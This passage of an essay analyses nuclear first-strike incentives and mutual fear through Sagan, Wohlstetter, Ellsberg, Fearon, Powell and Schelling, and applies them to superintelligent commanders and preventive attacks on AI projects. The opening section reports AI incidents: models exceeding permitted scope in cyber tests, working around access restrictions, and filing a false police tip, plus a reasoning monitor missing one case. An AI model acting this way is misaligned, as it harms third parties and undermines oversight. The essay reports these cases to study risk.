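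In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had switched on internet access deliberately, not through a hidden misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

These cases are weak evidence of how often an AI system would fail in nuclear command. The models were asked to attack computers and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the worst case, taking a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The way the failures combined is still relevant, because a nuclear command system could also contain a wrong setting that nobody had noticed, face a situation nobody had tested, and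 rely on an agent inclined to complete its mission.

Milder incidents show how an ordinary instruction can go wrong in an unusual setting. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a test on 18 July in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of mistake with three others, including working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some cases involved US government websites, and the company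 judged the effects minimal. A superintelligence would surely recognise a police form, so this error is weak evidence about one. It is more relevant that people let an agent act in places they had not looked at first.

### A team of agents

A large team of AI agents would be an organisation in Sagan's sense. Its members would not get tired, but they might have different jobs. If developers trained one agent never to miss an attack and another never to raise a false alarm, the two would have competing interests, as human departments do, and each might present its evidence selectively. Perfect rationality would not prevent this, because it can be rational for agents with different goals to hide evidence from each other.

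Giving every agent the same goals would remove that conflict. But if the agents were also copies of one model, they would share its weaknesses. Five officers who each had an independent 10 per cent chance of believing a false alarm would all believe it in one of every 100,000 cases, while five identical copies looking at the same data might all believe it in one of every ten.

Anthropic found a small example of this problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. One type of automated monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it, too, to treat the surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. For nuclear warning, this favours checking against separate evidence, such as the radars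 and satellites that contradicted NORAD's screens, over getting a second opinion on the same evidence. But the incidents each involved one agent working alone, so they provide no direct evidence of how a large team would fail.

### A government advised by AI

When human officials rely on AI advice, the human limits remain and the software adds new parts to the organisation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, had recommended the site as a target.

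*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises what officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts contributed to the strike, along with too much reliance on AI, the only cause named in the headline. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its review by late October, so AI's role remains unsettled.

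If Bloomberg's account is right, Minab fits Sagan's theory well. Old images, too few staff and trust in the machine were each manageable alone, but together they left no one who both doubted the target and had time to check it. There is little sign that AI targeting had made such errors rarer before then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, though this alone does not show that the software caused the rise.

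Nuclear command differs from the strike on Minab in that only the president can order a nuclear strike in the United States, and officers can compare a warning from one sensor with others. But a president with a few minutes to decide could not inspect the data behind a recommendation, and a nuclear target list can go out of date like any other. A superintelligent adviser would probably report that its images were old, but it could not determine what had changed since they were taken, and officials might ignore its caveats. Its good record might make this more likely, because a government that had rarely seen it make a mistake would have less reason to keep paying people to check its work.

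## Why might a perfectly rational actor strike first?

Sagan feared nuclear wars that no leader intends. A perfectly rational leader, human or machine, might also start a nuclear war on purpose, because attacking can have a higher expected value than waiting. Even a leader with no desire for conquest might attack because it thinks its rival is about to, or because it expects that it will soon be too weak to refuse the rival's demands.

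### Why owning weapons is not enough

When Wohlstetter wrote his RAND paper in 1958, most Western commentators believed war between two nuclear powers had become almost impossible. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Wohlstetter rejected this idea of an automatic balance because he thought most writers had badly overestimated what a country could still do after an attack.

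The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would appeal only to "an insane adventurer". He assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put each bomber's chance of surviving an attack at about one in a million, even if it had its own base and a very strong shelter. The Soviet Union could aim 1,000 missiles at each bomber, so each missile would need only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

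Other writers imagined Soviet bombers attacking over the Arctic and through the American radar line, giving plenty of warning. Wohlstetter called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". A perfectly rational attacker would instead choose the time and method that left its victim least able to respond.

He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

| Hurdle | Example of the difficulty |
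|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents | Allied governments might not accept trucks carrying nuclear missiles on European roads |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on alert at their bases do badly against missiles fired from the sea |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | An attacker can jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres |
| Reach enemy territory | Most American bombers could not complete the trip without using bases abroad |
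| Get past air and missile defences | Small missiles carry fewer decoys and jammers |
| Destroy the target | Strong shelters could raise the number of warheads needed to kill half of a large city's people from five to about sixty |

Meeting one requirement for retaliation easily may make another harder to meet. Submarines are hard to find but also hard to contact. Keeping armed bombers in the air protects them from attack but causes more accidents, such as the 1968 crash at Thule.

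A missile must clear every hurdle to destroy its target, so one weakness can stop most of a force. Suppose each of 200 missiles has an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles. About 66 would destroy their targets (200 × 0.8⁵). If the attacker finds a way to cut each missile's chance of surviving the attack to 10 per cent, only about eight would. A superintelligent rival could search all five hurdles for such a weakness.

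Wohlstetter thought a Soviet attack could be rational. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders could expect to lose fewer in a nuclear war, and were facing defeat in a regional war, a spreading revolt or an American attack, striking first might be "the smaller risk". The worst case would be if each superpower could destroy the other's retaliatory forces by striking first. He compared this to a gun duel in which only the first to shoot can reasonably hope to live.

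### How likely must an attack seem?

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, turned part of this argument into a formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). It uses the values that one side places on three outcomes:

- v11: there is no all-out war
- v12: the rival strikes first
- v21: this side strikes first

Let q be the probability that the rival will attack if this side waits. Waiting is worth (1 − q)v11 + q·v12, and striking is worth v21. The two are equal when

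q = (v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

A rational actor strikes first if it thinks the probability of being attacked is above a threshold, which Ellsberg called the critical risk, and otherwise waits.

Suppose Red values peace at 100 and suffering a first strike at 0. If Blue's forces are well protected, Red can expect heavy retaliation and might value striking first at only 20. Its critical risk is then (100 − 20) / (100 − 0) = 0.8, so it strikes first only if it thinks Blue is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. If Blue's forces are exposed, Red might destroy nearly all of them and value striking first at 90. Its critical risk falls to (100 − 90) / (100 − 0) = 0.1. Red still prefers peace, but it will now strike if it thinks Blue is more than 10 per cent likely to attack.

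Suppose that in a crisis Red puts the chance of an attack by Blue at 1 per cent, and then sees Blue's bombers leave their bases. If Red's critical risk (the probability of attack above which it should strike first) is 0.1, Bayes' rule implies that Red should strike if this movement is more than 11 times as likely when Blue is about to attack as when it is not. With a critical risk of 0.8, the movement would have to be more than 396 times as likely. Ellsberg pointed out that every warning system periodically produces ambiguous signs of attack. If a country's retaliatory forces are very vulnerable, its rival might rationally respond to one of these signs with a nuclear strike.

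This exposes a gap in Waltz's view that even a small chance of retaliation will deter. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units to retaliation made attacking worse than peace by 0.1 units on average, assuming the attacker would be safe if it waited. If suffering a first strike would also cost it 1,000 units, its critical risk is 0.1 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. That 1 per cent chance of retaliation deters it in quiet times but might not in a crisis. A 50 per cent chance of retaliation would raise the critical risk to about one in two.

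Critical risk also falls when peace becomes less attractive. If defeat in a regional war reduced the value Red placed on peace from 100 to 25, its critical risk in the well-protected case would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If peace were worth less than 20, Red would strike even if it were certain that Blue would not attack.

Adding weapons can increase the incentive to strike first. Ellsberg considered a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly reduce the value of a Soviet first strike, but they would do great damage if the United States fired them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet leaders value peace at 100, striking first at 40 and suffering a first strike at 0. Their critical risk, the probability of an American attack above which they would do better to strike first,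 is then 0.6. If the new missiles change the last two values to 38 and −100, the critical risk falls to 0.31. The missiles would also give the United States more to gain from attacking first, and Soviet leaders would know it. Schelling modelled how each side's fear of attack might increase the other's.

Ellsberg recommended submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles, which make retaliation more certain without greatly improving a country's own first strike. If retaliation would leave the attacker as badly off as its victim, v21 equals v12 and the critical risk is 1. A rational actor would then wait even if it were sure an attack was coming.

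Ellsberg warned that the Soviet Union might attack even when American estimates showed that it should not, because the estimates were wrong, circumstances had changed, or someone had acted on impulse or without authority. Better reasoning would prevent impulsive attacks, but wrong estimates and changed circumstances could remain a danger. Perfect rationality might also remove a useful hesitation. Suppose a leader's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which striking first is better than waiting, is 10 per cent. A human leader might still refuse to start a nuclear war over a 15 per cent chance of being attacked. A perfectly rational leader with the same values would attack unless it had a better alternative, such as moving its forces out of danger.

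### When no peaceful bargain is safe

Ellsberg's formula takes the rival's behaviour as a probability. Fearon instead asked what two rational states could agree on if each knew that the other might attack. In his model, states A and B dispute something with a total value of 1, and A receives a share x. The model uses four other quantities:

- pf: the probability that A wins a war if A attacks first
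- ps: the probability that A wins if B attacks first
- cA and cB: what the war would cost A and B, in the same units as the prize

A gains nothing by attacking if x is at least pf − cA. B gains nothing by attacking if x is no more than ps + cB. No share can satisfy both conditions if

pf − ps > cA + cB

In words, there is no self-enforcing peace if the first-strike advantage is larger than the combined costs of war.

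Suppose whoever attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so pf is 0.8 and ps is 0.2, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. The first-strike advantage of 0.6 then exceeds the total cost of 0.2. Each side expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a surprise attack, and no peaceful split can give both sides 0.7 of the prize. Both would prefer an equal split to attacking simultaneously, which would give each only 0.4 on average, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

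Neither side in this example has made an error. Both know the odds, the losses at stake and each other's motives. More intelligence would help them see the problem sooner but would not remove it.

Retaliatory forces that can survive an attack can restore peace by increasing the losses from war. If each side would lose 0.5 instead of 0.1, any share for A between 0.3 and 0.7 is stable, even with the same first-strike advantage. If each side's losses would equal the value of the whole prize, every division is stable. Such forces should also reduce the first-strike advantage, because the side that strikes first can no longer disarm the other.

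Peace can still be possible when attacking has an advantage. Fearon found that if attacking rather than defending reduces a state's losses but doesn't improve its chance of winning, the range of stable bargains shrinks but doesn't disappear. Offensive weapons can even make war less likely if they expose both sides to a greater risk of total defeat.

Fearon thought the extreme case was rare. Although European leaders seem to have greatly exaggerated the benefits of striking first in July 1914, they had been at peace with the same military technology and worried about losing the initiative only late in the crisis. He concluded that first-strike advantages usually worsen other causes of war, such as private information, by leaving fewer bargains both sides can accept. His argument is less reassuring about a new technology, because rivals would never have lived peacefully with the advantage it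 created.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats first-strike advantage as one of the ways a shift in power can lead to war. Powell points out that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Economic growth or a military build-up can also shift power and tempt the declining side into preventive war, in which it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

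Suppose that A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year but will have a 70 per cent chance from next year on, and that war permanently destroys a fifth of the prize. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize each year. If B waits, A will be able to expect 0.56 from fighting and will not settle for less, so B can get at most 0.44. To avoid war, A might offer B the entire prize this year. But if B values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, getting the entire prize this year and 0.44 every year after is worth only as much as getting 0.47 every year (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.44), so B does better by fighting now.

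A might sincerely promise to take less later, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. Fearon emphasises that B need not expect A ever to attack. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept. When both sides care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war takes a simple form:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so Δ(1 − d) is 0.32, which is more than d, and B prefers to strike first. If war destroyed half the prize, Δ(1 − d) would be 0.2 and d would be 0.5, so B would prefer to wait.

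The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose by the same amount in equal steps over eight years, A could make large concessions to B along the way. If A let B have the whole prize until the shift ended, waiting would be worth about 0.63 to B, more than the 0.56 it could expect from fighting. A rapid shift leaves too little time for such concessions.

Germany's position in 1914 partly fits the theory. Its leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue Balkan policies that endangered Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but once it was stronger it would have had every reason to push further. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

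Fearon also suggests that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own growth in power or sharing the source of that power, because its rivals then have less reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting other states gain territory when they gained some themselves.

### Would rivals attack an AI project?

If one country were about to develop a superintelligence that could locate a rival's submarines and shoot down the rival's missiles, power might shift very quickly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rational rival might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The rival would fear nuclear retaliation, but might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. This argument depends on the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence, chiefly that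 it would give a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, the race is extremely dangerous.

The leading country could promise not to abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why others might not believe it. Penalties that seem heavy now could become trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and the country's intentions could change with its leaders or as dominance came within reach. A machine with fixed goals might seem more dependable than an elected government, but only to a rival that could verify those goals and believed that nobody could alter or replace the machine.

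Patell and Guest think that reassurance would be easier if rivals were uncertain. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that superintelligence can bring decisive power, an even chance that, if it can, the leading country will get it first, and an even chance that this country would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. The chance of the worst outcome is then one in eight, and a modest improvement in trust might be enough to make waiting the better choice.

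A prominent proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, would use the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). A state would not seek dominance through AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference with the training of AI models, then move to open cyberattacks and later, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres or power plants. Its supporters believe this form of deterrence already exists, because large data centres are hard to defend. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, allow inspections, and build data centres away from cities.

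The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these precedents show that people take preventive reasoning seriously but are weak evidence that governments would act on it.

Critics fear that the arrangement would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's research intensely without knowing which advance should trigger an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also finds no single threshold, because it depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United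 States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also objects that the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which rested on both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to attack first.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a Cold War precedent for deliberate vulnerability. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, which helped preserve each side's ability to retaliate. But deterrence theory holds that a country is discouraged from attacking when its own cities are vulnerable to retaliation, and has a reason to strike first when its rival's weapons are vulnerable. An AI project could resemble either the cities or the weapons. If a country mainly stands to lose a valuable industry, the threat of sabotage may restrain it. If it expects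 the project to provide a decisive weapon, it has a reason to finish quickly and in secret, and its rival has a reason to attack early.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own systems and societies harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Greater resilience would reduce what a preventive attack could achieve, but it would not remove the fear that motivates one. A declining country might even become more alarmed if it could no longer stop its rival's project.

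Mazarr is not very worried about preventive attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances and at different times in different fields. In Powell's model, a slow enough shift in power leaves room for bargaining. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI systems doing AI research could produce a much faster shift. The case for preventive attack therefore depends on how fast power will shift, and they disagree about that.

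Fearon has since questioned whether the shift would overturn nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even very capable AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker could not test such a complex operation realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or disconnect systems from networks. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders might attack because they believe a disarming strike is coming, even if it is technically impossible. Perfect rationality would protect against such groundless fears, but a rational rival that could not see inside a secret project might still have good reason to think a disarming strike possible, and its critical risk might be low.

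## Does mutual fear build up between perfectly rational rivals?

The probability of attack in Ellsberg's formula may depend on fear, because each side can be frightened by signs of fear in the other. In his 1958 paper, Schelling asked whether a small danger of war between rational players could grow large through each side's fear of the other's fear. He found that this cannot happen in a simple game where each side knows how dangerous the other is, but it can when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems.

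### The householder and the burglar

Schelling's example was a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like him to go. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling saw the same problem in a business partnership where either partner could run off with the money, and in a gang under police pressure, where a member may inform on the others because he fears they will kill him to keep him quiet.

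One way to measure the danger is to give each link in this chain of suspicion its own probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot, a 10 per cent chance that he thinks the householder wants to, and so on. If any one link is enough to cause a shot, ten links make a shot 65 per cent likely (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and twenty make it 88 per cent likely. Schelling rejected this method because nothing in it determines the later probabilities. The householder has to guess each one separately, and the high total results from those guesses.

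### A game with a known danger

He replaced the chain with a game in which Red and Blue each choose to attack or wait. Red's payoffs are as follows, and Blue's mirror them:

| | Blue waits | Blue attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Red waits | 1 | −h |
| Red attacks | h | 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each country, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and suffering one is worth -h. If both attack at once, neither achieves surprise and the result is worth 0. As long as h is less than 1, both countries prefer peace to any other outcome.

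Schelling then gave each country some probability P of attacking even when it should not, and assumed that both countries know P. He left the cause open. The country might be irrational, it might launch its forces by accident, or it might prefer a surprise attack to peace without its rival realizing it. Perfect rationality would remove only the first of these causes. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, finds it ironic that people think game theory requires confidence in everyone's rationality, since in this game, the first significant one about war, each side worries that the other will attack irrationally.

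Suppose that Blue will wait unless it attacks for no good reason. Red can then expect:

- from waiting: (1 − P) × 1 − P × h
- from attacking: (1 − P) × h + P × 0

Waiting is better when (1 − P) − Ph is greater than (1 − P)h, which simplifies to

P < 1 − h

The critical risk in this game is therefore 1 − h, or 0.5 when h is 0.5. Ellsberg's formula gives one-third for the same values because it does not reduce the value of a first strike when the rival is attacking too.

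| Chance that Blue attacks for no good reason | Value to Red of waiting | Value to Red of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Red prefers to wait when it puts the chance of a Blue attack at 0.2. If Red is equally dangerous to Blue, Blue can do the same calculation and also prefers to wait. Red therefore has no reason to raise its estimate to account for Blue attacking out of fear, and Blue has no reason to worry that Red has done so, so mutual fear does not build up.

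At 0.6, Red prefers to attack. Blue can see this and attacks too, because a simultaneous war is worth 0 to Blue and suffering a surprise attack is worth −0.5. The chance of war rises from 60 per cent to certainty in one step, so further suspicion cannot raise it.

Schelling described the effect of mutual fear as all-or-none. Either the known danger is too small to make anyone attack out of fear, or it is large enough to make both countries attack. Which of these happens depends only on the more dangerous country. If Red would never attack without good reason, the chance of peace is 51 per cent when Blue has a 49 per cent chance of doing so, and zero when Blue's chance is 51 per cent. Schelling got the same kind of result when the countries moved in turn.

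Better reasoning therefore helps below the limit and does harm above it. If P is 0.6 for both countries and their leaders can't bring themselves to attack on purpose, there is still a 16 per cent chance of peace (0.4 × 0.4). Two perfectly rational leaders with the same values would have no chance of peace, even though both would rather be bound by an agreement to wait.

### Nervousness

Fear can build up if the householder shoots out of nervousness rather than calculation. The more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot, the more nervous he gets and the more likely he is to shoot first. The burglar notices this and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further.

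Suppose that each man starts with a 10 per cent chance of shooting, and adds to it half the chance he sees of the other shooting. Each man's chance rises from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and levels off at 20. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, both chances climb towards 100 per cent. In both cases, each man becomes more likely to shoot without ever deciding that shooting is the better choice.

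A rational player would normally either attack or not, so Schelling wondered how bad news could make it *somewhat more likely* to attack. This could happen if the player is a group that votes. If its members fear attack to different degrees and some may miss the vote, each increase in danger makes a majority for war a little more likely, even if every member votes rationally. A cabinet might behave this way, and so might a team of AI agents with different goals.

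### Imperfect warning

Schelling also found a way for fear to build up when each side is a single, perfectly rational decision-maker. A country's warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull, so that the country does nothing, or a seagull for a bomber, so that the country attacks by mistake. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but with any given equipment, the country has to decide how much evidence to require before it acts. If it requires less, it will respond to more real attacks but also to more false alarms.

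Schelling used R for the probability that the system recognises a real attack, and B for the probability that a false alarm makes the country attack. (The letters have nothing to do with Red and Blue.) The trade-off is

B = f(R)

where B rises as R rises. A country's total chance of attacking without good reason now has two parts, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of an attack from any other cause. A surprise attack succeeds only if the victim's system misses it, so the expected value of attacking a country that is waiting falls from h to h(1 − R).

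If p is the country's own chance of attacking, P is its rival's, and R′ is the reliability of the rival's warning system, the country's expected value is

V = (1 − p)(1 − P) + p(1 − P)h(1 − R′) − P(1 − p)h(1 − R)

The first term is the chance of peace. The second is the gain from a mistaken attack that catches the rival unprepared, and the third is the loss from an attack that the country fails to detect. When the rival becomes more likely to attack, the third term matters more, so the country usually does better by demanding less evidence before attacking. That increases its chance of attacking by mistake, which gives the rival a reason to demand less evidence too.

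Here is an example with invented numbers. Let h be 0.9, and let each country have a 10 per cent chance of attacking for reasons other than a false alarm. Each can choose one of two rules:

- a strict rule, which catches 50 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm
- a loose rule, which catches 90 per cent of real attacks and has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm

| | Value to Red of the strict rule | Value to Red of the loose rule |
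|---|---|---|
| Blue uses the strict rule | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Blue uses the loose rule | 0.653 | 0.656 |

If Blue is strict, Red does slightly better by being strict. If Blue switches to the loose rule, Blue's chance of attacking rises from about 11 per cent to 19 per cent, and Red does slightly better by switching too. After that, neither country gains by being the only one to go back to the strict rule. The chance of peace is 79 per cent when both are strict and only 66 per cent when both are loose. So a temporary scare that pushed Blue into the loose rule could leave both countries using it after the scare had passed, although neither had made a mistake. Schelling noted that when the game has more than one equilibrium, the outcome can depend on where the players start and what shocks they suffer.

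If countries can change their rules by small amounts, the outcome depends on how strongly each responds to the other. Suppose Red's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, and each country responds to every one-point rise in the other's chance by accepting a half-point rise in its own. Blue adds 0.5, Red adds another 0.25, and so on. The process settles with Red up by about 1.33 points and Blue by 0.67. If each country responded with 1.2 points instead, each increase would be bigger than the last (1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73) and the danger would keep growing. In Schelling's model, the process settles if the product of the two rates of response is less than 1.

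Blue's greater alertness also works against the spiral because it makes Blue harder to surprise. Red then gains less from attacking by mistake, so it has a reason to be more careful. Schelling thought this could sometimes outweigh Red's greater fear.

He also warned that some improvements in warning technology could leave both sides worse off. Suppose engineers improve the loose rule so that it catches 95 per cent of attacks with a 6 per cent chance of a false alarm. Each country now prefers the loose rule whatever the other does. If both had been strict before, the chance of peace falls from 79 per cent to 72 per cent. If engineers instead improve the strict rule so that it catches 80 per cent of attacks with the same 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, each country prefers to stay strict even if the other does not. Better sensors or AI analysis could therefore stabilize or destabilize a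 rivalry, depending on whether they make caution safer or a quick response more tempting.

In this model, a country that believes the alarm attacks at once. In practice, countries have usually responded to alarms with milder steps first, as when American bomber crews only started their engines in June 1980. The model best describes countries that rely on launch on warning.

### Helping the rival to feel safe

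In Schelling's model, both countries would be better off if they agreed to be less alert. If they were equally dangerous and had to use identical warning systems, they would do best with none, as long as even an undetected surprise attack was worth less to the attacker than peace. The benefits of detecting attacks would cancel out between them, while false alarms would hurt both.

Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count radars but can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure. A country might not learn that its rival had broken the agreement until the rival attacked. Two AI systems might in principle let each other inspect the rules they follow, but each would also need to verify that the other couldn't change its rules right afterward.

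Schelling therefore suggested changing things that the other side can observe. The two sides could agree to spend more on warning systems, and the richer one might pay to improve its rival's, because a rival that can detect attacks more reliably is less likely to panic or mistake a false alarm for an attack. They could also design forces that are no good for surprise attacks.

A country can even gain by weakening itself. Suppose that Blue has a 0.6 chance of attacking for no good reason, Red has no such chance, and h is again 0.5. As before, Red's preference for attacking leads both countries to attack, and both get 0. If Red visibly loses its ability to surprise Blue, attacking is worth 0 to Red and waiting is still worth 0.1. Red will then wait, and Blue, knowing this, has no reason to attack first, so Red gets 0.1 instead of 0.

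If surprise attacks by either country succeed only with probability Q, the condition for waiting becomes

P < 1 − Qh

When h is 0.5, halving the chance that a surprise attack succeeds raises the limit on P from 0.5 to 0.75. This can also make countries wait when a successful surprise attack would be worth more than peace. If h is 1.2, for example, both countries prefer to attack however trustworthy the other is, but if a surprise attack succeeds only half the time, they will wait as long as P is below 0.4.

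In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005) writes that a country can work with a potential enemy against surprise attack without giving up its own military policy, and that doing so may improve its military position. He compared such rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a private padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

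### If the rivals know less about each other

The reassuring half of Schelling's result depends on both countries knowing P and h. Even perfect reasoners might not know these values, because P depends partly on the rival's hidden faults and h depends on what the rival cares about.

O'Neill describes a model by the economist Barry Nalebuff in which a government estimates how likely its rival is to strike, depending on the chance of attack the rival perceives. An event in a crisis then drives up both sides' fears until they reach an equilibrium.

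Fear could build up between rational players if each country knows its own critical risk but not the other's. Suppose that no country would attack out of fear if the danger were below 10 per cent, and that each percentage point above that would make another 1 per cent of possible rivals attack. If each country also has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason, the danger stays at 5 per cent. If that chance is 12 per cent, the most nervous possible rivals would attack out of fear, which raises the danger to about 14 per cent. More would then attack, and the danger would eventually reach about 27 per cent. Each possible rival follows an all-or-none rule, but a country that doesn't know which one it faces sees the danger grow gradually, as in the nervousness model.

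Watching a rival's behaviour may not correct such fears. Powell (2009), in *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, models a crisis in which each state can keep raising the risk of war or back down, and resolute states are more willing to run that risk. As the crisis continues, each state becomes more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, their misperception therefore gets worse.

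Mutual fear can build up through sound reasoning. Suppose that half of all states are resolute and always escalate, while irresolute states escalate half the time at each step. By Bayes' rule, a state that has escalated once is 67 per cent likely to be resolute. After two steps the figure is 80 per cent, and after three it is 89 per cent. If two irresolute states had both escalated three times, each would be 89 per cent sure, wrongly, that the other was resolute. But the states in Powell's model also generally become less likely to escalate as the crisis goes on, so growing fear of a rival can lead to restraint.

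The result also depends on each country expecting the other to choose peace. When P is below the limit, Red does best to wait if Blue intends to wait, but to attack if Blue intends to attack. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Schelling assumed that two rational players would recognise that peace was best for both and choose it. O'Neill reports that later game theorists, including Robert Aumann, argued that the better outcome may not be self-enforcing. O'Neill thinks governments deciding whether to build weapons apparently end up with the worse outcome, each fearing that the other will arm.

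The closer P is to the limit, the less doubt Red can tolerate. With h at 0.5 and P at 0.2, Red will wait unless it thinks the chance that Blue will deliberately attack is above 37.5 per cent. If P is 0.45, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make Red attack (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.505). Red might reason perfectly and still doubt whether Blue does, or whether Blue knows that Red does.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. O'Neill's own model shows that even a small gap in common knowledge can matter. In the model, both superpowers know that nuclear superiority is militarily useless, and each knows that the other knows this. But neither is sure that the other credits it with knowing this. That doubt can be enough to make both build useless weapons. The model concerns arms races, so it doesn't show that the same gap would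 cause an attack.

### More choices and more countries

Schelling's players can only attack or wait, while real governments can usually negotiate, move their forces or give way. In the example where Blue's P is 0.6, Red expected 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from waiting. Suppose Red could instead end the crisis, and with it the danger of attack, by making a concession that left it with 0.4. Red would concede, and Blue, able to foresee this, would have no reason to attack out of fear. Blue might, however, create more crises to get more concessions.

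Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studies games that are completely stable despite a first-strike advantage. He identifies four general conditions that together guarantee this stability. He argues that strategists have paid too much attention to the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors. O'Neill notes that the game has complete information, meaning that each state knows the other's options and values.

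*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) presents a version of the model in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero. This excludes accidental or irrational attacks, the danger that Schelling called P. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that first-strike advantage need not make fully informed states attack each other on purpose. Superintelligent rivals might come closer to full information than human governments do, but only if they could not hide their values and capabilities from each other.

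Powell also considers what happens with more than two nuclear superpowers. If there are M of them, a crisis is still completely stable if no state would strike first unless it thought the chance of war was greater than

(M − 1) / M

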